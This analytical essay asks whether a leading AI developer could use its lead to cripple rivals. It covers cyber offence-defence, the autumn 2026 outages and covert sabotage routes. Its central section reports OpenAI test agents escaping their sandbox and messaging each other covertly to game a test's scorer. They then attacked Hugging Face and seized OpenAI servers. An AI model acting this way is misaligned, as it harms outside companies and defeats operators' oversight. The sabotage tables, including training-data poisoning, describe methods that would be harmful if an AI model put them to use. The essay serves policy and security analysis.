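Estimates of how much AI has sped up work at Anthropic differ. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed. Kwa (2026) infers a larger effect from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good as the old, he argues, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher can accomplish. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

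Both claims could be true, because a researcher's output can grow faster than the company's progress. If coding took up half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast, because the rest of the work would become the bottleneck. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

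AI is taking over more of the remaining work too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Choosing what to investigate is harder, but Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it.

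Even a large speed-up would have a limited effect on the advantage from a short lead. If progress became twice as fast as it is now, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 2.8. For the same lead to amount to a factor of eight, progress would have to become four times as fast as it is now. OpenAI and Anthropic are automating their research at the same time, so neither seems likely to reach that speed long before the other. A follower with far less compute could fall further behind.

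### The American nuclear monopoly

It is unclear whether a developer that gained a large advantage would use it. One precedent is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That contest was between national projects, though, and the American lead was far longer than any in AI today.

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to stop other countries from building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Harry Truman did neither, and in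 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war.

One reason was that the nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than it seemed to. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked attack on that scale abhorrent.

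In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. An AI developer could similarly underestimate how advanced a rival's unreleased models are.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether a lead speeds up further progress. A more capable AI system can help to build its successor, whereas owning atomic bombs did not help the United States to build better ones faster. A developer can also run as many copies of a model as its chips can support, while the American arsenal took years to grow. So a lead in AI could become usable sooner than the nuclear lead did.

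An attack on a rival's AI project could also be far less extreme than preventive war. Truman would have had to start a war openly and kill enormous numbers of people. A developer could damage a competitor's computers without killing anyone and might hope to conceal its role, so some of his reasons for restraint would be weaker. But Truman headed a government, while a company's executives would have to answer to one that might have good reasons to want their competitor to survive.

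## Whether better AI helps attackers or defenders of software more

To damage a rival's computers, a leader would usually need a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner did not permit. The leader's better models would help it find one. But the rival and its software suppliers can also use AI to look for flaws, and fix the ones they find. Much of this contest is the same whether the developers are companies in one country, companies in different countries or national projects, because they all depend on many of the same operating systems and programming languages.

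### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Robert Jervis introduced the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. If defending takes little effort and attacking takes a lot, neither side has much reason to start a war. A common rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many people believe attackers have the advantage in computer security, though scholars do not agree.

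The answer also depends on whether one measures spending or damage. If defenders spend far more than attackers but suffer only small, reversible damage, offence appears to have the advantage by the first measure and defence by the second. Hacking played only a limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example. Damage matters more than spending to a developer trying to cripple a competitor.

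*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. If two small armies face each other across a long border, the invader can look for an unguarded stretch. If both armies grow somewhat, the invader can send more troops through the gaps. But once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that searches for software flaws could follow the same pattern.

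### A model with 100 flaws

Suppose that developer B's software contains 100 flaws. Developer A has a 50% chance of finding each one, B has a chance p of having fixed each one, and all these chances are independent. A can use a flaw only if A has found it and B has not fixed it. The chance that A has at least one usable flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − p))^100.

If B has fixed 90% of its flaws, A still has a way in about 99% of the time, because on average five usable flaws remain. If B has fixed 99%, A's chance of having a way in falls to about 39%, and at 99.9% it falls to about 5%. Nearly all of B's protection therefore comes from fixing the last few flaws.

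The same model reproduces Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. Suppose that both sides search equally well, and that B fixes everything it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better AI for everyone would help attackers in the top half of this table and defenders in the bottom half. Nobody can tell which half describes real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. That number matters because with 10,000 flaws instead of 100, B would have to fix 99.999% of them to reduce A's chance to 5%.

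### Where the model goes wrong

The weakest assumption is that A and B find flaws independently. Their searches are likely to overlap, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find and similar models probably find similar flaws. If every flaw that A can find is among the 90 that B has fixed, A has no way in, even though ten flaws remain.

A lead has the opposite effect. If A's model can find a kind of flaw that B's tools always miss, the ten flaws B has left may be the ones A finds. B would then be safe from attackers with older models but vulnerable to A. When B has fixed 90% of its flaws, A's true chance of finding one that remains could therefore be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how much the two searches overlap.

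An attacker may also need more than one flaw. Suppose A has to get through three layers of defence, each with its own 100 flaws, and B has fixed 99% of the flaws in each. A's chance of getting through all three is only about 6%, compared with 39% for one layer. But this calculation also assumes the layers are independent, and a single stolen password might open all three.

Some flaws would affect almost everyone at once. RSA, a widely used encryption method, lets computers check that a website or a software update is genuine. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, an alarmed article in a commercial newsletter, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) passed on then-unconfirmed rumours that researchers might soon be able to break the standard version of RSA. If A secretly found a way to do this, it could impersonate B's suppliers even if B had fixed every ordinary flaw in its own software.

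The number of flaws is also fixed in the model, but in reality new code, including the fixes themselves, keeps adding more. A fix protects B only once it is running on B's machines. If B's suppliers find and repair 99.9% of the flaws, but B installs only 95% of the repairs in time, about 5% of the flaws are still open, and A's chance of finding a way in is about 92%.

### The case for attackers and the case for defenders

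In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers warned that new AI capabilities could shift the balance towards offence. Lohn collected nine arguments on each side. Some favour attackers, who need only one success, can choose the target, moment and goal, and can find targets easily. Defenders have more bureaucracy, have weaknesses in common and must keep their systems running while they repair them.

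AI could strengthen several of these advantages, since an attacker can set thousands of copies of a model to search for one opening. According to Common Dreams' *Ro Khanna Explains 'What's Really Going On' With Series of Tech Outages* (2026), the investment firm Bridgewater Associates also concluded that defenders have the heavier burden, because they must fix every flaw before someone exploits it. That slightly overstates the burden, since B has to fix only the flaws that its attackers can find, though it does not know which those are.

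Being able to choose a target also helps an attacker less in a contest between two developers. A criminal can try a thousand companies and rob the weakest, but a developer that wants to cripple a particular competitor has to attack that one, however good its security. Lohn notes that large technology firms, unlike small organisations, can afford skilled teams to watch for intruders around the clock. AI could therefore make the internet as a whole more dangerous without making B much easier to attack.

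Defenders have advantages too. They decide how to build their networks, can observe what happens on them and can prepare to recover from damage. The attacker has to get through every layer of defence, needs time to do it and risks escalation. Lohn also notes that defenders outnumber attackers. AI can add to these advantages, because B can give a model all of its source code and let it spend weeks openly searching for flaws, while A's model may have to work from outside and avoid setting off alarms.

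Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. She said in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) that companies using AI can find ten times as many flaws, but that some of the fixes cause problems when companies install them on a large scale.

Lohn concludes that the subject has too many parts for a single answer, and describes 44 ways in which AI could affect attack, defence and the character of cyber conflict. He separates advances that a few organisations control from advances that have spread to everyone. This distinction matters a lot here because the leader still has that control during its lead.

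### Sharing the model or keeping the flaws

The leader decides who uses its best model first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and maintainers of widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. The partners used the model to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

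Those are the company's own figures, and we can't tell from a count of flaws what share of the total was found. Anthropic also said that the software's maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws found by then. In the model above, fixing 1% of the flaws would leave B almost as exposed as before.

Still, a programme of this kind protects the leader's competitors too. Lohn points out that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organisations, because much of the protection comes from the companies that write the software. If A helps Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a vulnerability, B can install the same fix without access to A's model. But no outside partner would search for vulnerabilities in software that B wrote itself, such as its training code, so B would depend on its own model or one it could buy.

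If A keeps its model and its discoveries to itself, it can use its lead to build up a stock of software flaws that only A knows about. The stock loses value as other developers catch up. Each flaw stays usable for roughly the sum of four periods: A's lead, the time a defender with an equally good model takes to find the flaw, the time to write a fix, and the time to install it.

Suppose that A is three weeks ahead, that B's suppliers then need two weeks to find the flaw, and that writing and installing the fix takes six more. A could use the flaw for 11 weeks, whereas it would have stayed open for six if A had reported it at once. These numbers are invented, but for about three weeks Anthropic was the only developer publicly known to have the cyber capability described earlier. With a lead of six months and the same delays, A could use the flaw for about eight months, unless a third developer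 found it sooner.

A large stock of flaws would stay useful longer than a single flaw, because A would need only one to remain unfixed. But A would have to leave its own copies of the shared software unfixed or fix them privately. If B or a criminal found the same flaw, they might use it against A. Using a flaw also risks losing it, because an investigator who discovers the break-in may work out how it happened and get the flaw fixed everywhere.

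A national project could more easily keep its best model for attacks than a company could. States already keep secret hacking tools, and Lohn describes states as the only attackers that can claim a legitimate use for such tools. A company has a commercial reason to do the opposite, because it can sell its skill at finding flaws to businesses that fear attacks. In a newsletter, Nanos and colleagues forecast that AI companies will earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027. A company that kept its best model for attacks might give up some of that revenue.

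### The autumn of 2026

Defenders had more software flaws to fix in the autumn of 2026 than many could manage. Mother Jones reported that security staff had nicknamed October "Black October" because of a wave of newly announced flaws. The Straits Times reported that researchers and companies had publicly disclosed 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly twenty times as many as in November 2025.

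Congressman Ro Khanna blamed the rush on GLM-5.3, Zhipu AI's open-weight model, which he said lacked safeguards and helped people carry out attacks. Bridgewater found that attacks surged around the time of the model's release. If Khanna was right, a model six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability was enough to force defenders everywhere to hurry. But the timing is weak evidence, since American models had been finding large numbers of flaws since the spring.

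Then several important American systems failed within a week. *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day* (Jones, 2026) lists them, along with some smaller failures.

| November 2026 | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Microsoft | Outlook for close to 24 hours, other services to a lesser degree | A hidden software defect |
| 13th | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures for more than four hours | A badly installed router |
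| 16th | JPMorgan Chase | Online services at Chase, with delays at other large banks | A software bug |
| 16th to 17th | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal communications network | Installing security fixes |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI, said at the same hearing that there was no sign of malicious activity in any of them (CBS News, *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*).

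Officials and commentators often gave a second explanation, that a rush to fix AI-discovered flaws had caused the outages. Mother Jones found that only the NSA's outage had an explicit, public link to AI. Clayton had said that the agency was fixing a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that researchers had relied heavily on AI to discover it. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), a source told The Record that Clayton was right about PHP, but The Record could not establish whether AI had found the flaw.

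The Vanguard USA also cited two unnamed people who said that most of the outages appeared to come from the rush to install software fixes. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks had given the same explanation, though JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug.

### What investigators found later

Microsoft (2026) gave the fullest explanation in an incident report dated 20 November. A hidden defect made some of its servers stop responding under heavy load. It caused no trouble until planned maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams application moved onto the same servers, and North American use reached its daily peak. When those servers failed, Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to working ones, which spread the problem around the world.

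The defect came from a fix. Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive, said the company had prepared the fix for these particular servers and began installing it worldwide in July (ITPro, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). It ran for more than three months without an incident. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones. Microsoft told Mother Jones that the outage was not related to cybersecurity or AI, and July was well before Black October. The failure therefore does little to support the claim that the autumn rush caused the outages. It is good evidence that a fix can do serious damage months after it appears to have worked.

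Microsoft then needed time to find and repair the defect. Engineers had to restart the affected servers before applying the new fix, then restart them again to activate it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

The FAA's failure had even less to do with AI. Its chief, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician in Arkansas had tried and failed to install a new router in October. The technician tried again on 13 November, without realising that the fibre-optic line had a fault. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. Bedford called this the preliminary root cause.

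The contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, believed its device had worked as the installer configured it, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. The three accounts differ on who was at fault, but all concern a routine change from copper wire to fibre. They therefore don't support Nanos and colleagues' use of the FAA as an example of what a rushed fix can do.

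Some people rejected the official account from the start. Rodney Gullatte Jr., whose company tests clients' security by breaking into their systems, told Jones that the failures were definitely a cyberattack. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had no inside information but thought it highly unlikely that so many accidents would happen in such a short time. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the government's assumptions.

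Several failures close together are weak evidence of an attack, because a general rush to change software would also produce them. People also notice ordinary outages more after a spectacular one. The Microsoft and FAA failures now have specific technical explanations that don't require an attacker. The public knows much less about the failures at Chase and the NSA, and an intelligence agency might have good reasons not to disclose a break-in.

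Even experts who accepted the patching explanation said it was unproven. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said she was "fairly confident" that the push to fix new flaws was the main cause, but that there was no "smoking-gun explanation". Vasant Dhar of New York University said that nobody had fully explained anything. Some banks and financial firms reported cyberattacks in the following days, but said these had hit outside suppliers and had not interrupted their own services.

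### Finding, exploiting and fixing

Finding flaws has sped up most. Arun Sundararajan, also of New York University, told ABC News that finding flaws had become dramatically better, while fixing them had not sped up as much. A model can examine old code as fast as its owner can pay for computing time, but whoever fixes the code may have to keep a bank or an airport running at the same time.

Exploiting a flaw takes more work than finding it, because the attacker has to turn it into a reliable way to do something useful. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told The Straits Times that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the year's 100,000 disclosed flaws, or about 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, since successful attackers try to stay hidden, but not every newly found flaw becomes a working attack. AI is also making exploitation faster, as AISI's tests on simulated networks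 showed.

A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Defenders then have to choose between installing the fix immediately and testing it first. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told The Straits Times that emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Each fix may alter a component that many other programs depend on.

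AI can write fixes quickly, and Nanos and colleagues expect models to produce changes faster than people can review them. But someone still has to find out how a change behaves on old equipment, under heavy load and alongside everything else on the network. Microsoft's defect went undetected through several weeks of gradual installation and three months of normal use. More capable models might catch more of these problems in advance, but restarting a server would still interrupt its work.

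A lead therefore helps the leader find flaws faster and probably turn them into attacks faster. It speeds up the installation of fixes much less, and only for defenders who have access to the leader's model. A frontier developer has newer equipment than the FAA and plenty of engineers, so it can probably update faster than most organisations, although restarting thousands of machines could interrupt a training run. How fast it updates could matter more than a small difference between models. In the example with an 11-week window, B would gain three weeks by eliminating A's lead, but five by cutting the time to write and install a fix from six weeks to one.

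## Cyberattacks on a rival developer

Suppose developer A has found a way into developer B's computers. A could steal, interrupt, destroy or publish B's work. The ratings below are estimates, because nobody is known to have tried to cripple a frontier developer in this way.

| Aim | What limits the damage | Likely result for B | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights, code or data | B still has its own copies | Little direct harm | Degradation |
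| Interrupting services or training | B can restart | Delay of hours to weeks | Degradation, if A keeps doing it |
| Destroying weights, code or data | Backups | Delay of days to weeks | Lasting disablement, if no good copy survives |
| Publishing secrets | New models make old secrets less valuable | Degradation for some months | Lasting disablement, if customers and investors leave |

A leader has less reason to steal than a follower does, because it already has the better model. But A could still break in to look at B's unreleased models, and might find out for the first time how far ahead it is. It could also read B's plans and undercut B's prices. After such a break-in, B would still have everything it needs to keep working.

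If A published B's best weights, B would lose sales until it had a better model, which at the current pace might take a few months. The leak would also help every other follower, including those trying to catch A, and it would not hurt a developer like Zhipu AI that already gives its weights away. Leaking customers' private data could harm B for longer, because B cannot make that data obsolete with a new release.

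Destroying B's work would do the most damage, and A's chance of success depends on how B protects its copies. Suppose B keeps three copies and A has a 50% chance of destroying each. If each copy has its own administrator and passwords, A has only a 12.5% chance of destroying all three. If one account controls them all, the chance is 50%. B also saves its progress during a training run, so if last week's save survives, B loses a week of computing rather than the whole run.

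A could gain B's staff and chips through these attacks only if the damage left B so short of money that it had to sell.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The closest real case was in July 2026, when AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out long series of actions by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Hugging Face mostly supplies other developers, so it is not a rival in the way B is.

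In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that its customers' models have. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

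The agents should not have been able to communicate with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server that OpenAI had provided only for installing software. The investigators came from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and OpenAI gave them access to its records. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. OpenAI confirmed that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

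Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th | Agents set up their message board and reach the internet |
| 10th | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
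| 11th | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12th | Agents gain control of machines in several parts of its network and copy private test files |
| 13th | Last recorded action |
| 16th | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it |
| 20th | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21st | OpenAI says so publicly |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They altered one of the company's private repositories, but the change never reached a product.

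Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, almost three a minute. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models took the solutions from Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that this was wrong, or at least imprecise, because the agents reached a smaller internal database, not the main one.

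Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test's scoring program worked. The companies had also thought at first that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task. But they expected the program to check how they had obtained the data and to reject any answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check, but the belief that it existed was part of the reason about 700 agents attacked a company.

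That account has some gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the activity was also missing from their data.

### Detecting the attack and finding the attacker

Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of suspicious signals revealed the intrusion. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said the security team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. So many attempts at once did not look like the work of a person.

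Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that an alert had gone unanswered for a while.

By 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face had closed the way in, removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It was still replacing credentials as a precaution. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, so some of the attackers may have run out of time.

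Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to understand what had happened. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The company then ran Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, but for this part of the defence, having a model that would do the work mattered more than having the best one. A developer under attack by the company that sells it AI services would have even more reason to have a model ready to run on its own machines.

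OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended and nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, other activity in OpenAI's research systems triggered an alarm. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

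A deliberate attacker would not have called Hugging Face to exchange information. Hugging Face might still have worked out who was responsible, because it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own records and had recovered some of the agents' logs. A careful attacker would try to leave neither behind, but would find it harder to disguise its abilities. If only A's models could have carried out an attack, that alone would make A a suspect, though investigators who did not know about A's unreleased models might not realise this.

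### What a deliberate attack would change

The attack did not cripple Hugging Face. In September the chipmaker Nvidia announced a deal to buy it for $12.93 billion, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). But the agents had no reason to cripple it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

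The attack could probably have done a lot of damage. OpenAI says the agents had shown that they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, and an intruder with that access might have deleted data or shut machines down. Hugging Face cleaned up quickly after the theft, but we don't know how quickly it could have restored its systems if the attacker had spent that weekend destroying them.

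The agents also disrupted OpenAI's own systems, which is better evidence about attacks on a frontier developer. In May the agents had begun using the software server to pass messages and reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on 4 July.

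The next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It took the server offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the following day. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and gained control of part of OpenAI's research cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

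OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products. But it had to rebuild a cluster of machines along with the database and storage behind it, and it cut off its research environment from much of the network. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving the model mainly responsible and closely related models. Two days later it stopped all training of that model and of others derived from it. In its first statement OpenAI admitted that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but did not say how much time it lost.

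An attacker might therefore delay B without destroying anything, because B would have to stop work to find out what the attacker had accessed or changed. The OpenAI case probably makes this look easier than it is, since the agents started inside the company's network with permission to run programs. An outsider would first have to break into the network and gain the ability to run programs there.

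A might get in through one of B's suppliers. The agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, and then used a machine belonging to another company's customer as a base for the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that companies that provide shared digital infrastructure could become especially valuable targets. An attack on such a supplier could also harm its other customers, perhaps including A, and would bring in more investigators.

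### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (International Security, 2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that cyberattacks often achieve less than people expect because attackers usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the attack takes effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how well the attacker can determine what happens.

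The trade-off exists because a hacker works secretly inside systems that someone else designed and runs. Learning how such a system behaves takes time, and an attacker in a hurry may miss the parts that matter or cause effects they didn't expect. A more damaging attack usually requires deeper access, which takes longer to get and gives the victim more chances to notice. Even an attacker who moves slowly may lose that access if the victim updates its software.

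Maschmeyer tested the idea on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was far more destructive, partly because it spread by itself. It also spread beyond Ukraine, including to companies in Russia, and caused damage around the world that the White House put at $10 billion.

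If A has a few weeks before B catches up, it needs to attack quickly and do enough damage to keep B behind. By Maschmeyer's reasoning, A would then have little control over the attack. If the attack spread from B to a shared cloud provider, it could damage A's own training runs and turn the provider's other customers against A.

AI might make cyberattacks faster, as the 13-hour advance through Hugging Face's network suggests. Many copies of a model can study different parts of a system at once and share what they learn. But working in parallel also makes them easier to detect, and the number of simultaneous attempts was one of the things that alerted Hugging Face.

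OpenAI had almost no control over its agents in July. They crashed an OpenAI server, misunderstood the test they were trying to pass and attacked another company for days before OpenAI realised it. The agents were better at controlling each other, and even developed signals for holding or vetoing an action, but this does not help an operator whose aims differ from theirs.

But OpenAI was not trying to direct the attack, so the episode provides little evidence about how well an attacker could control such agents. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents taking the same test could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. An attacker might use similar methods to keep its agents on a chosen target. If people also had to approve each risky step, the attack would slow down again.

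The agents never tried to do damage, so we can't tell from the incident whether AI would make a quick attack more destructive. A model might learn B's network in a day, but A still could not rehearse on B's real backups or know in advance how B's staff would react.

### How well developers protect themselves

The usual scale for an AI developer's security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues defined five levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

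| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Developers do not claim to be at the top of this scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should protect its weights from sophisticated attackers without state backing, but explicitly excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders from that claim. This level of protection is roughly level three, the upper end of the range that *Against racing to AGI* gives for AI companies.

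The levels measure protection against theft, and a developer could be better protected against theft than against destruction. Frontier weights are very large files, so a company can give itself time to catch a thief by limiting how much data leaves its network. An intruder who wants to delete the files does not have to move them. B could be at level three for theft and still lose a week's work to a less capable attacker.

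RAND's budgets also assume that the attacker pays people to do the work. A developer with hundreds of capable AI agents could do the work of a team much larger than its own staff, so a company might attack a domestic or foreign competitor with a level of skill that once required a state. A national project would also have the state's hackers, and could use spies and recruit insiders.

OpenAI's report describes one developer's defences in unusual detail. The company had described its test environment as "highly isolated", yet many separate jobs used the same credentials for the software server. One of the machines that agents took over on 19 July had a publicly known Linux flaw. A company can fix ordinary mistakes like these without a better model.

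OpenAI has since begun rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that an attacker may already control any one part of them. It also plans regular automated security tests, and it recommends that other organisations have their own AI agents continually try to break into their systems. Some older precautions worked in July. Hugging Face let only certain machines and network connections reach its main database, which kept the agents out even after they had broken into much of the surrounding network.

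## Covert sabotage of training, hardware and staff

Covert sabotage is damage that the saboteur wants the victim to mistake for ordinary failure. If developer A wrecks developer B's data centre, B knows it has an enemy and can go to the police, the courts or its government. If A secretly spoils B's training run, B may blame its own engineers and start again. Covert sabotage therefore suits a leader that wants to keep rivals behind and has a lot to lose from retaliation. But staying hidden limits the harm, because A can cause only the kinds of trouble that B already expects.

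B already expects frequent interruptions when it trains a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. The machines still spent more than 90% of the time on useful work, so a few extra interruptions would delay B very little.

A would do more damage by spoiling the model itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which gives a saboteur cover. If the model was disappointing, B's engineers would probably suspect bad data, a poor design or a mistake in the code before they suspected A.

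### Ways into a project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, concerns sabotage between states, but companies could use some of the same methods. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Route | What it could cost B | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Hours to months, depending on their access | Access records, or failures that follow one person's work |
| Training data | Weeks to months if B has to retrain | Comparison with original copies, or tests of the finished model |
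| Training process | All the work done since the damage began | Repeating part of the run on other machines |
| Chip factories | Months of deliveries | Factory tests, or complaints from other buyers |
| Cooling | Hours to weeks | Temperature sensors and site engineers |
| Power | Hours to weeks, or longer if B loses large equipment | The grid operator's investigation |

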